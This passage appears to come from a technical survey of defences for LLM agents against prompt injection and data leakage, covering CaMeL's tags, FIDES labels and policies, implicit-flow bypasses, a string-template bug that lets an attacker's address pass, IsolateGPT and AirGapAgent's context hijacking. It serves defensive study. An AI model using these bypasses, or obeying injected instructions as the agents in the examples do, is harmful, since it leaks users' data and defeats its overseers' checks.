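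Tags also have to follow information that passes through a condition. Consider a program that emails an outsider "rich!" if an account balance is above some threshold. The word itself isn't secret, but receiving the email reveals something about the balance. CaMeL handles this case correctly by applying the condition's tags to everything inside the `if` statement, and therefore refuses the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that a slightly longer program gets around the protection. It works roughly like this:

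```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter tags it as secret. The assignment `rich = False` doesn't run, so `rich` remains true and keeps its public tag. The last line then tests a public variable, so CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns about the balance in both cases because CaMeL updates tags only on the branch that runs, and skipping a branch can also reveal information. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. One standard remedy is to stop the program whenever a secret condition would change a public variable.

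An outsider would struggle to exploit this flaw, because the planner that writes the program never reads the outsider's text. Garby and colleagues found another flaw that looks easier to exploit. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a string template, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. If the planner happened to write `to=f"{address}"` in line 5 of Bob's program, Mallory's address would pass the sources check. She would need to control only the address, which she already does. This seems to be a programming bug that developers could fix without changing the design.

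The loop that handles failed programs is harder to fix. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter prompts the planner for a new one, which starts without the old tags. But the planner's input now includes an error message that may depend on private or untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can also reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest.

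These gaps matter because CaMeL's protection against a substituted address depends on its record of where the address came from. Garby and colleagues note that no theorem shows that the record is complete for every program the planner might write. CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work.

### Are the tags capabilities?

CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but a capability in the classical sense is itself the right to use a resource, as in Hardy's solution for the compiler. Odersky and colleagues trace that sense to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

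CaMeL's policies check a value's tags before a tool call, but the tags don't themselves grant the right to make the call. For example, the interpreter already has access to the email tool, whether or not `address` has a trusted source tag. The policy uses that tag to decide whether a particular call may go ahead. The tags would restrict nothing without a policy that checks them.

Classical capabilities and CaMeL's reader tags therefore prevent different things. An agent that has classical capabilities only for reading the user's files and emailing Bob cannot write to Mallory, but an injection could still make it send Bob the salary file. CaMeL prevents this by keeping the reader tags attached to the file's contents as they pass from one tool to the next.

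Classical capabilities protect better than tags against the planner's own mistakes. If the planner misinterprets a request and plans to delete the user's files, every argument may come from the user's own words, and a policy that checks only sources will allow the deletion. An agent without a capability for deleting files could not carry out that plan.

Some designs combine the two. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a capability is an unforgeable identifier attached to a grant:

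$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

The grant specifies the holder *h*, a purpose *p*, the kinds of data *L* that the holder may carry, the operations *O* it may perform and the destinations *S* it may send data to. The number *d* limits how many more times agents can delegate the grant, and *r* records whether somebody has revoked it. The grant is a capability in the classical sense, since an agent needs it to act, but it also restricts which data the agent may carry.

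Odersky and colleagues show that classical capabilities can also control the flow of data. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala, whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code holds. TACIT puts secret text in a container called `Classified`. The agent's program can apply a function to the text inside, but the compiler rejects the function if it holds any capability, such as access to a file or the network. For example, the function can count the words in a secret contract but can't send them anywhere, and the count stays inside a container. Unlike CaMeL, which follows data while a program runs, TACIT checks the code beforehand.

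"Capability" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for CaMeL's tags. They resemble capabilities in one respect, since neither model can forge them as long as the interpreter works correctly. But the set of readers is closer to an access-control list, which classical capabilities were meant to replace, and the set of sources is a record of origin. "Label", the usual term in information-flow research, would describe them better.

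### Python as the language for plans

CaMeL's designers chose Python because it is popular and language models write it well. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that Python is poorly suited to security. It doesn't fix the types of variables in advance, its exceptions can divert a program from its normal course, and reflection lets a program inspect or change itself while running. Tallam and Miller say these features make it difficult to analyse a plan before running it and prevent strong guarantees about where information can go.

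They propose replacing Python with a small, purpose-built language that would have bounded loops, explicit conditions and simple function calls, but no reflection. Tags would be part of its type system, so a compiler could reject a forbidden flow of data before any tool ran. FlowCaml, an older research language, already enforces information flow this way.

The case against CaMeL's version of Python is weaker than this suggests. Tallam and Miller give no example of a CaMeL plan that uses reflection, and their bibliography cites the wrong paper for CaMeL. CaMeL's restrictions already keep its plans fairly close to the simple language they want. Nikolaou and colleagues could translate the plans into finite-state models, which list the possible steps of a program, and check some properties before execution. Other properties depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared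 file, and a new language would not change that.

Tallam and Miller's concern about exceptions is more convincing. If a program raises an error only when a secret meets some condition, the error reveals whether the condition held. They would have functions return errors as ordinary values, so that the program handles success and failure in the same way. TACIT similarly converts exceptions into values, which a program can then put inside a `Classified` container.

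Garby and colleagues point out a deeper problem in CaMeL, the lack of a formal definition of how tags should pass through a program. The rules are whatever its Python code does, which makes mistakes such as the string-template bug hard to find. They propose a small language with precise rules and machine-checked proofs that information cannot escape those rules, except for a limited leak through whether a program finishes. A precise specification would help CaMeL even if its plans were still written in Python.

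Models have seen no examples of a new language in training, though, which can make it harder for them to write correct code in it. In one demonstration by Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a factorial function that the interpreter could parse, even with a summary of the syntax in its prompt. Python has the advantage of being familiar to models, but CaMeL's restricted subset of it limits what a planner can write. Odersky and colleagues argue that adding user-defined functions to this subset while still checking each part of a plan in advance would require an analysis whose computation can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

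Scala avoids some of this trade-off because it is an established language with a compiler that can track capabilities. Odersky and colleagues tested three models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the generated programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and task type, and the models usually corrected them within one or two tries. Scala's capability tracking is experimental and rare in training data, so these results suggest that a planner does not need a language as familiar as Python.

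## Information-flow labels and what they prove

Garby and colleagues pointed out that CaMeL has no formal definition of how its tags should pass through a program. Information-flow research has such definitions, which give each piece of data a label from an ordered set, fix how labels combine, and specify which leaks a system can exclude by following those rules. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) on these ideas. A FIDES label records how secret a piece of data is and how much the system trusts its origin. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call.

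### Lattices and joins

The simplest labels have two levels of integrity and two of confidentiality:

$$\text{trusted} \sqsubseteq \text{untrusted} \qquad\qquad \text{public} \sqsubseteq \text{secret}$$

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the first label to the second. Public text may go into a secret file, but secret text may not go into a public one. Trusted text may likewise go anywhere that accepts untrusted text. Untrusted data ranks above trusted data because a higher label only means more restrictions on use.

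When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that is at or above both. A full label is a pair, and the join works on each half separately:

$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret})$$

A salary record from a company's database and a page from the open web each have a restriction that the other lacks, so neither one's label is above the other's. A text that draws on both has both restrictions. An ordered set in which labels combine this way is called a lattice.

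Companies usually need finer distinctions than public and secret, so a label can also be the set of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. In general, for two sets of permitted readers *S*₁ and *S*₂:

$$S_1 \sqcup S_2 = S_1 \cap S_2$$

A smaller set of readers is a higher label because it is more restrictive. For integrity, the sets contain possible writers, and the join is their union. CaMeL combines its lists of readers and sources in the same way.

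The rules need only an order and a join, so labels can record other things too. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a label names the users who must approve an action. The join is again the union, so an action based on two documents needs approval from every user named in either document's label.

### How one email restricts a conversation

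Costa and colleagues first add labels to an ordinary agent loop, in which the planner reads every tool result. Security researchers call this taint tracking. It works as follows:

1. The user's request enters the conversation with the lowest label, trusted and public.
2. The planner keeps one label for the whole conversation, which is the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. Each reply from the model gets the label of the conversation the model has just read.
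4. If the reply is a tool call, the call and its arguments get that label too. The policy then allows or refuses the call.
5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may read.

Step 3 is as conservative as CaMeL's rule for the quarantined model, which treats everything in the prompt as a source of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking information flow through a language model more precisely as an open problem.

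Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails came from outside the company.

| Event | Label of the new message | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model asks to read the emails | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The emails arrive | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
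| The model asks to send the summary | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

If the policy allows only trusted calls to send messages, it blocks the last call. An outside email with no attack in it, such as a supplier's newsletter, would have the same effect. The restriction also lasts, because a join can raise a label but never lower it. If the user then asks the agent to book a meeting room, the policy blocks that call too, even though every detail of the booking came from the user.

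Researchers call this label creep, and it also affects who may read the agent's work. *APPA* (2026) describes a label-tracking system for agents that gives each run a set of permitted readers and a trust level. When the agent reads a new source, the system keeps only the readers permitted by both the run and the source, and the lower of their two trust levels. After a few documents with different audiences, there may be no permitted readers left.

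Labels are still more flexible than the fixed division in Dual LLM, where the model that reads untrusted text can never call tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats that division as a special case of label tracking. In its own system, a subordinate agent can call tools without restriction until it reads something untrusted.

### Two policies

Let a tool call *f* have the label ℓ_f, and let its arguments have the labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. Costa and colleagues define a policy for consequential actions, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. It allows the call only if

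$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\text{trusted}, \_)$$

The blank means that any confidentiality level is allowed. The decision to make the call and all its arguments must come from trusted data.

Their confidentiality policy covers calls that send data to somebody. If *S* is the set of people who may read an argument and *R* is the set of people who will receive it, the policy allows the call only if

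$$R \subseteq S$$

For an email, *R* contains the recipients. For a message to a group chat, it contains all the members.

The confidentiality policy only ensures that no data reaches an unauthorised reader, so it doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete a report, or send fifty copies of it to a colleague who is allowed to read it.

The policy for consequential actions, used alone, lets the agent send secret data to people not on the data's list of readers, provided the decision came from trusted text. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer. Researchers call this robust declassification. Declassification means releasing data to people its label excludes, and it is robust when an attacker cannot cause it. Costa and colleagues reason that a release in a trusted context was probably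 intentional. With both policies in force, the agent cannot send the contract to the lawyer, even at the user's explicit request, unless somebody first changes the contract's label.

Costa and colleagues used looser versions of these policies in their experiments. The policy for consequential actions checked the label of the call but ignored the labels of its arguments. Sending an email required only one of the two policies to pass, while adding people to a calendar event required both. In the request to send Bob a document, Mallory has replaced Bob's address in the meeting notes. If the planner passes along the address through the quarantined model without reading it, the call stays trusted. The confidentiality policy fails because Mallory may not read the document, but the other policy passes, so the email goes to Mallory. The rule for sending money had the same weakness because it also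 checked only the call's label.

The formal policy would stop both attacks because it covers the arguments, but it would also stop many useful messages, including any summary of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise for messages: the call and the recipient must be trusted, but the body does not have to be. That rule would protect Bob's document from Mallory and still let the agent send the project summary to the manager.

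### Hiding only what would raise the label

Separate labels for the call and its arguments are useful only if the planner can make a trusted call with untrusted arguments. In the simple loop it can't, because whatever the planner reads raises the label of everything it writes afterwards. Like Dual LLM, FIDES solves this with variables, but hides data more selectively.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation. If adding a part would raise the conversation's label, FIDES hides that part behind a variable name and lets the planner read the rest. For example, if a tool returns emails with trusted dates but untrusted subjects and bodies, the planner reads the dates and gets variable names for the subjects and bodies. A hidden value keeps its original label when the planner passes it to a tool, so the untrusted text doesn't change the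 label of the call.

In one of the recorded runs, a user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages in a simulated Slack workspace and add Alice to it. Outsiders can influence the channel names, so FIDES hides them. The planner fetches each channel's messages by passing the hidden names, and gets back lists in which the senders and texts are hidden too. One list is empty, so the planner adds Alice to that channel, completing the task without reading any channel names or messages.

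The planner did count the messages, though. Anyone who can post in the channels can change those counts and so affect where Alice ends up, while the conversation keeps its trusted label. A count can hardly carry an injected instruction, but it is still information from an untrusted source.

Selective hiding gives the planner more information than Dual LLM does, without reducing security as measured by the labels. If the conversation is already untrusted, hiding another untrusted email would not improve security by that measure, so FIDES leaves it visible. In principle, FIDES hides secret data by the same rule, but the version in the experiments considered only integrity when it created variables and relied on the policies for confidentiality.

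Some tasks require the planner to know what a variable contains. FIDES has an `inspect` tool that reveals the value and raises the conversation's label to match. Revealing a whole email brings back the original problem, so the planner can instead inspect only a short answer from the quarantined model, as in the meeting-request task.

### Output types and the arithmetic of small answers

The planner specifies the type of answer it wants, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. FIDES can enforce the type by constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens that the quarantined model can produce. It then adds the type to the answer's label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

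$$\text{Boolean} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A policy can then make exceptions for small answers. It might accept an untrusted Boolean, but not untrusted free text, as a basis for a consequential action. Accepting untrusted data for a trusted purpose is called endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification. The policy could also declassify a Boolean computed from a secret.

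The argument for such exceptions is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for a choice among three tasks. But the amounts add up over repeated answers, since *k* yes-or-no answers can form 2ᵏ different sequences. Identifying one of *N* possibilities therefore takes log₂ *N* yes-or-no answers, rounded up.

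| Information | Number of possibilities | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| A salary in whole dollars, below $131,072 | 131,072 | 17 |
| A 40-character instruction in lower-case letters and spaces | 27⁴⁰ | 191 |

The salary takes only 17 answers because each question can halve the remaining range, beginning with whether the salary is at least $65,536.

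In FIDES, the join of Boolean and Boolean is Boolean, so a conversation with twenty yes-or-no answers has the same label as a conversation with one, and the label can't be used to limit the number of answers. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also examine the history of the run, and such a policy could set a limit. A limit of five answers, for example, would leave an attacker a choice among at most 32 outcomes.

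An attacker also needs the planner to ask the right questions. A planner that has read only trusted text has no reason to ask seventeen questions about somebody's salary. However, a user may well ask the agent to flag the urgent messages among fifty emails, which produces fifty answers that outsiders can influence.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how much harm each bit can do. In another recorded run, a user asks the agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it for four nights if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, the planner inspects the single word "true", and the agent makes the reservation. As with the meeting request, an outsider who controls the answer can determine what the agent does. This may be acceptable here, since the user chose to make the booking depend on the rating, but a single bit could also determine whether the agent makes a large payment.

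The one-bit limit depends on constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues left out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. The planner in that version could request a Boolean, but the quarantined model was not constrained to return one.

Another way to lower a label is to run a document through an injection detector and mark it as trusted if the detector raises no alarm. Costa and colleagues mention this option and warn that it can dilute the guarantees. A detector can be wrong, whereas a Boolean never carries more than one bit. To limit the damage from errors, *APPA* lets a classifier label unlabelled data only up to a ceiling that a developer has set in advance. Its formal guarantee still assumes that the classifier never assigns a looser label than complete manual labelling would.

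### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Information can also escape through a decision, as with the "rich!" email that CaMeL refuses to send. Consider an agent that can read the payroll and send messages to Priya, who is not allowed to know Dana's salary:

```
salary = read_salary("Dana")
if salary > 100000:
    send_message("Priya", "The review is complete.")
```

The message contains nothing from the payroll. But if Priya knows how the agent works, she can infer from its arrival that Dana earns more than $100,000, and from its absence that Dana doesn't. This is an implicit flow. It would be explicit if the agent put the salary in the message.

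The stricter of two standard definitions rules out both. Write *d*₁ =ₚ *d*₂ when two states of the data agree on everything public and may differ in their secrets. A program *P* has the property of noninterference if

$$d_1 =_p d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_p P(d_2)$$

This means that changing the secrets never changes anything an outsider can observe. The salary agent fails this condition because Priya gets a message if Dana earns $120,000 but not if she earns $80,000, even when all public data is the same.

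Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, wanted a definition that matches what taint tracking does in practice. They take one run of the program and extract the changes it made to the data, leaving out the decisions that led to them. The result is a function *g*, which one can apply to a different starting state. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *g* that a run can produce,

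$$d_1 =_p d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_p g(d_2)$$

When Dana earns $120,000, the run yields a *g* that sends Priya the fixed sentence. This *g* would send the same sentence from a state in which Dana earns $80,000, because it no longer includes the test on the salary. When Dana earns $80,000, the run yields a *g* that sends nothing from any starting state. Both functions pass, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks one bit. If the message contained the salary, *g* would send different text from different states and the agent would fail. Sixteen more runs with well-chosen thresholds could reveal Dana's exact salary, and every run would pass.

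Noninterference doesn't strictly imply explicit secrecy, although explicit secrecy is often described as the weaker property. Suppose a program sends Priya Dana's bonus if the bonus is zero, and otherwise sends her 0. Priya gets 0 every time and learns nothing, so the program satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because the extracted *g* for the first branch sends the bonus itself, whatever its value.

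Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because they judged noninterference too restrictive. They argue that under noninterference, an agent that has called a tool that may read secrets could no longer call any tool that may write where outsiders can see. For example, an assistant that had opened the user's calendar could not post in a public channel for the rest of the run. They add that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, make the same trade-off.

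That precedent is less reassuring for agents under attack. Schoepe and colleagues note that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous when the code is malicious, because the attacker then chooses which flows to use. Garby and colleagues add that the property is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. A language model's input is an extreme case, because text that arrives as data can determine the next action.

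FIDES would nevertheless block the simplest version of the salary agent. Once the planner has read the salary, everything it writes is labelled secret, including the harmless sentence to Priya. The leak returns if the sentence is public text that FIDES stored in a variable earlier. A variable keeps its own label when the planner passes it to a tool, so the message is still labelled public and passes a policy that checks its label, even though the decision to send it depended on the salary.

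Costa and colleagues also apply the definition in a way that misses some leaks. Under explicit secrecy, the designer decides which parts of a system are data and which are control, and Schoepe and colleagues suggest counting anything that directly contains secrets as data. Costa and colleagues count the tools' stored data as data but treat the conversation as control. Suppose an agent reads Dana's salary, 120,000, into the conversation and then emails it to Priya. By then the figure is part of a fixed command, so *g* sends 120,000 even if Dana's salary is different in the other starting state. The agent therefore satisfies this version of explicit secrecy while leaking the whole number.

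FIDES's labels do block that email, so the mechanism is stricter here than the property meant to describe it. Costa and colleagues prove only a supporting lemma about the property and do not fully prove that their loop satisfies it. The case for FIDES therefore rests more on its rules for combining and checking labels, which are simple enough to inspect, than on a theorem.

### Following decisions as well as data

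Other designs do track implicit flows. The usual method is to keep an extra label, called the program-counter label, for the conditions that led to the current step. *SPA* (2026) applies it to plans that the system checks before running them. When a plan reaches a condition *p*, the label inside both branches becomes

$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(p)$$

where λ(*p*) is the combined label of the data that the condition tests. In the salary agent, the condition is secret, so sending anything to Priya from inside the branch is also secret and the check rejects the plan. CaMeL does something similar while a program runs, but misses some leaks from the branch that it skips.

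*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) adapts a definition between the two, observable secrecy, which shows where such misses come from. The definition keeps the conditions in the extracted run but replaces each branch not taken with a step that does nothing. For the salary agent, it detects the leak when Priya gets the message. When she gets none, the extracted run no longer contains the sending step, so the definition misses what the absence of a message reveals. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of trackers between simple tainting and full information-flow control. Trackers that catch more leaks also reject more programs.

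Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for their small language. Their version is probabilistic because a language model may give different answers to the same input, whereas Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model.

None of these properties covers timing. Suppose the salary agent runs an extra ten-second calculation only when Dana earns more than $100,000, then sends Priya the same message either way. The delay still reveals whether Dana earns more than that amount. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and network packet length from their model.

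### Tracking only the inputs that mattered

Label creep comes from the assumption that everything the model reads affects its answer. Siddiqui and colleagues try to relax that assumption without trusting the model to report its own sources. In their example, an agent searches for the population of New York City and finds about 8.4 million on a trusted page and around 8 million on an untrusted one. The agent answers 8.4 million. Conservative tracking labels the answer untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough to produce it.

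Permissive tracking tests whether that is so. Let *C* be the documents that the model has read, *x* the prompt and *y* the answer. For a lower label *L′*, let *C*|*L′* be the documents with labels at or below it. The method accepts *L′* if

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C|_{L'}) \le \lambda$$

Here *U* is the negative perplexity of *y*, which is higher when the model gives *y* a higher probability, and λ is the largest drop in *U* the designer will tolerate. The software searches for the lowest labels that pass. It then runs the model again on only the permitted documents, discards the original answer, and returns the new one with the lower label.

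The second run is essential for security. An attacker might well manipulate the probability test, for instance by making a malicious page appear to have had no influence. But the model never reads that page in the second run, so the page can't affect the wording of the new answer. If the software drops a document the answer needed, the answer may get worse, but it won't contain anything from above its label.

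The choice of label can still carry information. The test that selects *L′* uses the original answer, which may depend on every document. An outsider who plants a confusing page may therefore determine whether the final answer counts as trusted, which could decide whether a later tool call goes ahead. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy does not cover.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 models, which are now old. In a synthetic test, the method had to find which of 14 documents, each with a different label, were enough to answer a question, out of 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible subsets. It found exactly the right documents in 85.94% of cases with both the 7-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in only 1.59% of cases with the smaller model and 12.70% with the larger one.

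The results were more modest on pairs of reliable and fake news articles. With a retriever that always found the relevant articles, the smaller model lowered the label in 56.72% of the cases where this was possible, and the larger one in 39.26%. When the method lowered the label, it had dropped a document that the answer needed in 22.73% of cases with the smaller model and 18.59% with the larger one. For agents that use tools, Siddiqui and colleagues report a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases, but they tested only 40 conversations, which they wrote by hand.

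The method is sensitive to λ. If λ is too low, hardly any label improves, and if it is too high, the software discards documents needed for the answer. The number of tests depends on the lattice. There is only one smaller set of documents to test when the only labels are trusted and untrusted, but the number of tests can grow exponentially when every document has a different label.

Permissive tracking also can't help when the necessary information exists only in an untrusted source. If Bob's address appears only in the meeting notes, the trusted documents can't reproduce it, so it stays untrusted. If the user's contacts also contain the address, the method could recover a trusted copy. If the model took Mallory's address from the notes instead, that answer would be improbable given the contacts, so the address would keep its untrusted label and a policy that checks the recipient would block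 the email.

Conservative tracking is much simpler and needs no estimate of influence, but it blocks harmless actions. FIDES uses it and relies on variables to keep the conversation's label low, though Costa and colleagues say their framework could also accommodate permissive tracking. Variables work when the planner doesn't need to read the untrusted data, and permissive tracking works when the data turns out to have been unnecessary.

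Researchers have since proposed finer measures of influence. According to Costa and colleagues, the RTBAS system estimates influence either from the model's attention, the internal weights that link each output token to earlier ones, or by using another model as a judge. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly each span of the input affects the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. Such measures could avoid the need to run the model repeatedly. But if a system lowers a label based only on a score, the suspect text has already been in the model's input, and an attacker can search for text that scores low and still changes the answer.

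## Keeping apps, tasks and agents apart

Tags and labels stay with data while one agent works on one request. But many assistants also run apps from several developers, remember facts for months, serve more than one person and pass work to other agents. Data can move between these settings unchecked. Isolation separates the settings and lets data pass between them only at a few checked points. The designer has to decide where to put the boundaries and what may cross them.

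### Three leaks and a definition

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines leakage across contexts as information from one context appearing in another "whose permission boundaries do not cover the data". This clearly covers a customer-service agent that looks up one customer's balance and later mentions it to another customer, but the definition is harder to apply to other cases.

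Suppose a user tells an assistant about recent heart surgery while arranging a doctor's appointment, and the assistant mentions it when booking a restaurant table. Most people would call this a leak. But both tasks belong to the same user, who gave the assistant access to everything, so the definition can't be applied until somebody specifies what a restaurant may know. That rule can't simply exclude medical notes, because the assistant should tell the restaurant about a peanut allergy.

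The definition works better when a travel app uses shared memory to read what the user told a health app. The boundary is clear because the user gave the data only to the health app.

Leaks between users' sessions can be harder to recognise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group. When one member runs crystallography experiments, the agent records the successful methods and settings in a shared "playbook". A colleague later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished work. If the agent had instead suggested the same settings to the colleague without saying where they came from, it would be less obvious that information had "appeared" in the second session.

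*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* covers that case with a broader definition that includes data from one context influencing actions in another. Read literally, though, the definition nearly covers harmless cases too, such as an agent that learned from one user how the group formats its dates. Any definition needs some account of which data flows are proper, and a list of permissions provides only part of that account.

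Both papers point out that common benchmarks cannot detect these leaks because they clear the agent's memory between tasks. Such benchmarks would miss, for example, an agent that sees administrator credentials while debugging and reuses them four days later for an unrelated job.

### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tackled leaks between apps. In the assistants they studied, one model's input held the descriptions of all the apps, the user's data and the earlier conversation. IsolateGPT instead gives each app a "spoke" with its own process, language model instance and memory. A central hub handles communication with the user and connects the spokes, as an operating system's kernel connects programs.

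The hub has a planner, a memory of the user's dealings with all the apps, and an operator, which is ordinary code with a fixed sequence of steps. Each spoke has an operator too. Only operators exchange messages, so no app's model can write directly to another's. A request to email a file from a cloud drive runs like this:

1. The hub's planner chooses the email app and notes that it will probably need the cloud drive.
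2. The hub's operator takes the data that the email app needs from the hub's memory and, with the user's permission, passes it to the email spoke.
3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that other apps might offer, but doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
4. The spoke's operator asks the hub for the file function and receives two formats, one for the request and one for the reply.
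5. The spoke fills in the request. The hub compares it with the plan from step 1 and shows the user a permission dialog, which includes a warning if the plan did not call for this exchange.
6. If the user agrees, the drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's consent. The email spoke must also ask before sending the email, because nobody can undo that.

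In IsolateGPT, a format specifies the function's name and the type of data in the message, and the operators drop any message that doesn't match. This works well for dates and whole numbers. Free text can still carry an injected instruction, which IsolateGPT relies on the user to notice.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. The test had 1,598 attacks, made up of the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent and 544 new ones aimed at data in the system's memory. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% produced a permission dialog, each with a warning. Those attacks would succeed only if the user clicked through the warning, and the study didn't test how often people would, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

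In one smaller demonstration, a malicious fare app called QuickRide told the model to add $10 to MetroHail's fare. VanillaGPT followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only QuickRide's own model, which had no access to MetroHail's fare. The later attack in the ACE paper used the app descriptions, which IsolateGPT's hub still reads. Wu and colleagues left attacks within a single app out of scope, so a hostile email can still take over the email app, though not the cloud drive.

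Another demonstration involved no attacker. A user gave a health app his name, date of birth, email address and a history of heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma. He then asked for a flight to Paris, and the travel app's description requested any personal information already on record. VanillaGPT sent the travel app everything, including the medical history. IsolateGPT tried to send the same data, and only the user's refusal stopped it. He then had to enter his details again. Isolation let him block the transfer, but IsolateGPT could not determine that the airline needed his name but not his medical history.

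The main drawback of isolation in 2024 was slower responses. IsolateGPT matched VanillaGPT's accuracy on tasks involving apps, and took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the queries. Queries that needed several apps took 65 seconds on average, against 30 for VanillaGPT, and those that needed ten or more took 127 seconds, against 58. On a sample of queries, IsolateGPT's cost was 1.85 times as high. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch and had not optimised the prototype, so a finished product should do better. But they granted permissions automatically, so these times don't include a person reading the dialogs.

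### When the same fact may and may not pass

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that addresses the question IsolateGPT left to the user. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* while arguing against public surveillance. Under this theory, no fact is private or public in itself, and a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a physician who may tell other doctors a patient's symptoms to get help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. According to *the danger of contextual integrity*, a critical paper, this has become perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

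Researchers usually describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as a promise of confidentiality. A change to any of these can make a proper flow improper. For a user who wants help with three tasks, the norms might be:

| Information | Doctor's appointment | Dinner at a restaurant | Job interview at the same restaurant |
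|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | Share | Share | Withhold |
| Heart surgery | Share | Withhold | Withhold |
| Previous employers | Withhold | Withhold | Share |

No single secrecy label can reproduce the first row. Labeling the allergy secret would keep the restaurant from cooking safely for the user, while labeling it public would let anyone have it. A set of permitted readers works better because it can name the restaurant, but it can't reproduce the last two columns, which have the same recipient and different answers. Either the label would have to include the task, or the software would have to decide separately for each task.

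Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, chose to decide afresh. Their design uses two models. The user first states a task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant. A minimiser then selects the data relevant to that task, and a second model, which has only this selection, talks to the restaurant:

$$U_{min} = M_d(t, U) \qquad\qquad \text{answer} = A_d(q, t, U_{min})$$

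Here *U* is all the user's data, *t* the task, *d* a general instruction about privacy and *q* the outsider's question. The minimiser *M* never receives *q*, so the outsider cannot influence the selection. If the outsider has a good reason to want something more, the system asks the user, who can approve that one item.

The separation protects against what Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a setting where sharing would be appropriate. In one example, the restaurant's message says that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. The agent reasons that saving the planet matters more than keeping an age private. More plausible stories also work. Most facts are appropriate to share in some setting, so the outsider only has to convince the model that it is in such a setting.

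The tests used eight tasks and 20 invented users, each with 26 items of data. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, decided which items were appropriate to share for each task, and the researchers checked its decisions. Six items, including religion and social security number, were inappropriate for all eight tasks, and no item was appropriate for all eight. A fixed label of "share" or "withhold" on any of the other 20 items would therefore have been wrong for at least one task.

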